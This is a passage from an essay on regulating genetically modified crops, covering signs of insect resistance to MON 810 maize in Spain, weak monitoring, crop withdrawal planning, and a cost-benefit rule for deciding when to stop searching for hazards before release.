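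The monitoring did find signs of one listed hazard, pests becoming resistant to the maize's insecticide. In 2021 the Mediterranean corn borer did unexpected damage to MON 810 in Girona, in north-eastern Spain. When researchers expose young borers to a set dose of the insecticide, more than 99 percent should fail to reach the next stage of growth. In Girona the figure was 95.7 percent in 2022, 93.1 percent in 2023 and 91.8 percent in 2024. This decline is worrying, although resistance has not yet been confirmed.

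Even here the monitoring was weak. For a related pest, the European corn borer, researchers are supposed to be able to detect resistance genes once they reach a frequency of 3 percent, but they have never reached that sensitivity since adopting the present test in 2016. In 2024 they aimed to collect 1,000 larvae and found 458. The company also left the word "teosinte" out of its literature search, although this wild relative of maize now grows in some Spanish maize fields.

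Inf'OGM's *In Spain are some insects beginning to resist GM maize* criticizes the companies for never fully making the improvements that experts have requested since 2010. Messéan and colleagues largely agree that many of their recommendations were not followed. Yet they propose reducing general monitoring for unexpected effects to literature reviews and a better system for farmers' complaints, because two decades of wider surveillance have found nothing. Dropping questions that produce no useful answers makes sense, but farmers complain only about harm they notice and blame on the maize. Farmers would not have complained to a drug company about missing vultures, for example.

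### Before and after wide planting

The table shows which measures a regulator can still use once a modified crop covers much of a country.

| Measure | Before release | Once seed is widely planted |
|---|---|---|
| Independent hazard lists | Can change or stop the crop | Can still guide monitoring and restrictions |
| Separation from other crops and food | Practical in a laboratory or small trial | Difficult, because seed and grain have mixed |
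| Small first release | Possible | No longer possible |
| Comparison group | Regions that do not have the crop yet | Only where some people or farms still avoid it |
| Traceability | Easy to build into seed sales | Possible for fields, much harder for mixed grain |
| Withdrawal | Easy | Depends on stocks of other seed and on whether the plant survives in the wild |

A crop that Europe imports but does not grow is easier to contain. In *AP149 monitoring plan*, a company expects an imported maize to enter the environment only through spills. Workers can remove stray plants by hand, by machine or with weedkillers that do not contain glyphosate or glufosinate.

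Withdrawing a crop that farmers already grow takes preparation, because they need other seed to plant. If 1 percent of fields still grow an older variety, and each of these fields can supply seed for 50 others, farmers could replant half the land the next year. If nobody has kept the old variety in production, they may have to wait several seasons. A regulator could require seed companies to maintain a minimum stock of alternative seed as a condition of approval.

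Spain is fairly well placed to withdraw MON 810, because the authorities record the location of every plot each year and maize rarely survives without farmers. Teosinte could complicate a withdrawal because it can cross with maize, but surveys have found no hybrids with MON 810 in the field. The plan for responding to problems is less reassuring because, according to Messéan and colleagues, it does not clearly specify what the company would do if it confirmed resistance.

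### When to stop looking

Lindhout and colleagues conclude that safety managers can never finish identifying hazards. That is true, but a regulator has to decide at some point whether farmers may plant a crop. In a reply to readers, Browning suggests stopping after a reasonable search that finds nothing, and continuing if the search is still finding hazards.

This is a good start, but it leaves out the cost of waiting. A better rule is to continue while new hazards of consequence keep appearing and another round of searching is worth more than the delay it causes. Let *q* be the probability that one more round finds a serious hazard, *V* the harm that people would avoid by finding it before release, and *C* the cost of the round, including the delay. The search is worth continuing if

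*qV* > *C*

Suppose each month of delay costs 2 million euros, and finding a serious hazard in time would save 100 million. Early reviews have found several serious hazards, so the regulator puts the chance of finding another in the next month at 5 percent. That month of searching is worth 5 million euros on average, more than the delay costs, so the search should continue. If the next few reviews find only trivial hazards and the chance falls to 1 percent, another month is worth only 1 million, and the search should stop.

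Both *q* and *V* are partly guesswork. Repeated reviews that find nothing justify lowering *q* only if the reviewers could have found something. A team that finds nothing in five reviews with the same checklist may have run out of ideas, so a regulator should try at least one different method or group before stopping. The regulator should also decide independently of companies and campaign groups. A company bears much of the cost of delay but often little of the harm, and a campaign group may bear neither.

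*V* depends on how easily people could limit the harm later. If a crop is easy to trace and withdraw, finding a hazard before release prevents less harm, and the search can end sooner. *V* is much larger, and a longer search is justified, if the crop could spread into the wild or come to supply most of a staple food within a few years. The harm from delay varies just as widely. If 500 people die for each year that golden rice is delayed, each extra month of searching leads to about 40 deaths and would have to prevent more than that on average. A small first release can reduce this harm, because some people benefit from the crop while the search continues.
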